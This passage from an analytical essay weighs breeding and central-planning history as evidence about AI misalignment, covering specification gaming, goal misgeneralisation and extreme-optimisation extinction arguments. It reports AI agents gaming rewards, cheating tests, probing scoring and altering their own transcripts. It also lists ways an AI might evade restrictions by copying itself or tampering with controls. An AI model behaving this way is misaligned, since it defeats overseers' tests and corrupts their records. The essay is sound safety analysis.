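A gets the highest ratio because the breeding experiments would be hard to explain if ignored traits were usually safe. B gets a low one because people often knew about the harm, and because a long history will contain some oversights even if makers are usually careful. The cases don't support C, because neither the chickens nor the Chinese officials acquired unwanted aims from the targets.

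Someone who already thought A was 80 percent likely would move to 92 percent, a much smaller change. These figures also assume that AI training resembles breeding closely enough for the record to apply. Someone who starts at 25 percent, thinks this assumption has a 60 percent chance of being true, and would ignore the record if it were false ends up at about 40 percent.

Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found a similar difference in the wider evidence. It found strong evidence, from both human institutions and AI, of *specification gaming*, which means satisfying the letter of an objective without achieving what its makers intended. The evidence was weaker for *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns an aim that matches the intended one during training but differs from it afterwards. Goal misgeneralisation is one way C could come true.

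Hadshar also interviewed six researchers who work on catastrophic risks from AI. Several said that empirical evidence was only a small part of their reason for concern and that they relied more on conceptual arguments. So even very worried people may have become worried for reasons other than cases like these. The review predates the recent experiments on reward hacking, which are better evidence for C than anything in farming.

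### Breeding animals to be tame

Farming also offers evidence for optimism, because people have mostly succeeded in breeding docile animals for thousands of years. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment in which he bred the fur-farm foxes that were least hostile to people. Lyudmila Trut, who later ran the experiment, reported that 18 percent of pups were eager for human contact by the tenth generation and 35 percent by the twentieth.

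Christiano argued in 2022 that animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because developers can choose what to reward. He thinks breeding people to be friendly and to accept correction would probably work, at least within the current range of human abilities. He tentatively concludes that it might keep working far beyond that range if the smartest of the friendly people kept careful control of the breeding.

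By the standard used above, successful breeding for docility should count slightly against C. If the probability of that success is 0.7 when C is true and 0.9 when C is false, then the probability of C falls from 25 percent to about 21 percent.

A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superhuman AI, has replied that selection controls only what somebody checks. A tiger's orange coat hides it from its prey, which see orange poorly, but looks very bright to people. Pug breeders got the faces they wanted, but the dogs also got breathing problems. The breeders also started with dogs, which people already understood fairly well, whereas nobody understands much about how a large AI system works inside.

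A critic of this reply pointed out that developers can train a system on billions of examples of what they want, far more than any breeder could use. Neural networks also tend to learn simple rules that fit the examples, so a system is less likely to have strange hidden behaviour than the tiger suggests. But the simplest rule that fits may still differ from the one the developers intended.

Another difference between foxes and AI systems matters more for C. A fox can't work out what the experimenter is measuring and pretend to be tame until the test is over, so breeders can identify aggressive foxes and exclude them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to work out how their test was scored, and some looked for ways to alter their own transcripts.

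Docility also does nothing to protect anyone the owner chooses to ignore, so tame animals are relevant to C but not to A.

Anyone who dismisses the foxes because AI training isn't really like breeding should discount the lame broilers for the same reason.

### What happens at the extreme

No breeder or planner has ever optimised without limit, but some arguments about AI concern what would happen if a system did. *Extinction Risks from AI* examines the claim that almost any goal, if pursued to the extreme, would end in human extinction. It focuses on what a model would need to include to test the usual argument for this claim, and leaves open whether the claim is true.

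It compares this to an argument about whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A rough model could settle the argument, but not one in which the Moon stays still. For extinction, the paper says an informative model must meet at least these conditions:

- It can't treat things people care about, such as "human" or "harm", as ready-made labels, because part of the problem is how hard they are to define.
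- The AI must be able to change or dismantle almost anything around it.
- Human extinction must be a possible outcome.
- The AI must have some way around restrictions, such as influencing other agents, copying itself, tampering with the restriction, or using something its designers didn't know about.

The model's builders must also have tried to make it realistic. If they want a proof, experts must be able to find the AI's best strategy, and each added condition makes this harder. The alternative is to experiment with increasingly powerful AI, which would be dangerous if the claim is true. The paper concludes that the risk might be real but undetectable with current scientific methods.

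Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model seems to fail the first condition, because everything people value in it is already a number on a list. The historical cases do better there, since they happened in the real world. Soviet whalers also got around restrictions by misreporting their catches. But planners needed people and were limited in what they could dismantle, so the cases can't show where unlimited optimisation would end. Humanity would have survived the Great Leap whether or not the claim about extreme optimisation is true, so its survival isn't reassuring.

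The cases can still help with parts of the argument, such as how hard it is to specify what people want or to enforce a limit. The paper suggests that splitting the question into smaller parts might produce useful results.

### History and the laboratory

In laboratory tests, researchers can count successes as well as failures. METR could measure how often o3 cheated, but nobody can calculate a similar figure for planners. Researchers can also change one thing at a time, whereas historians can't rerun the events of 1958 with less determined planners. Hadshar describes an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents, given a faulty objective, departed further from the intended goal than less capable ones, sometimes suddenly. Gao and colleagues found that their larger model began to do worse at about the same point as their smaller one, so the effect may depend on the task.

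But many laboratory failures leave out the people who would have to deal with them. For example, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent drove in circles, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, and scored more than it would have by finishing the race. The failure didn't hurt anyone or involve anyone whose career depended on defending the score.

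History is better evidence about what people do after a failure. In these cases, some leaders punished their critics and some breeders knowingly carried on. Even if a company's tests show that its system is dangerous, they can't show whether the company will act on the results.

Deployed AI systems are starting to provide both kinds of evidence. Hadshar cites an AI system used in American healthcare that took patients' expected costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Hospitals spent less on Black patients because those patients had less access to care, so the system rated them as less ill than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. The proxy was faulty, and the people affected had no say in the system. Researchers could also check its scores against patients' actual health, whereas nobody could do a similar check for most of the villages in Xinyang.

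A collection of such cases that includes only failures will have the same selection problem as the older ones. To estimate how often training goes wrong, researchers would also need to know how many systems were trained in similar ways without serious trouble.
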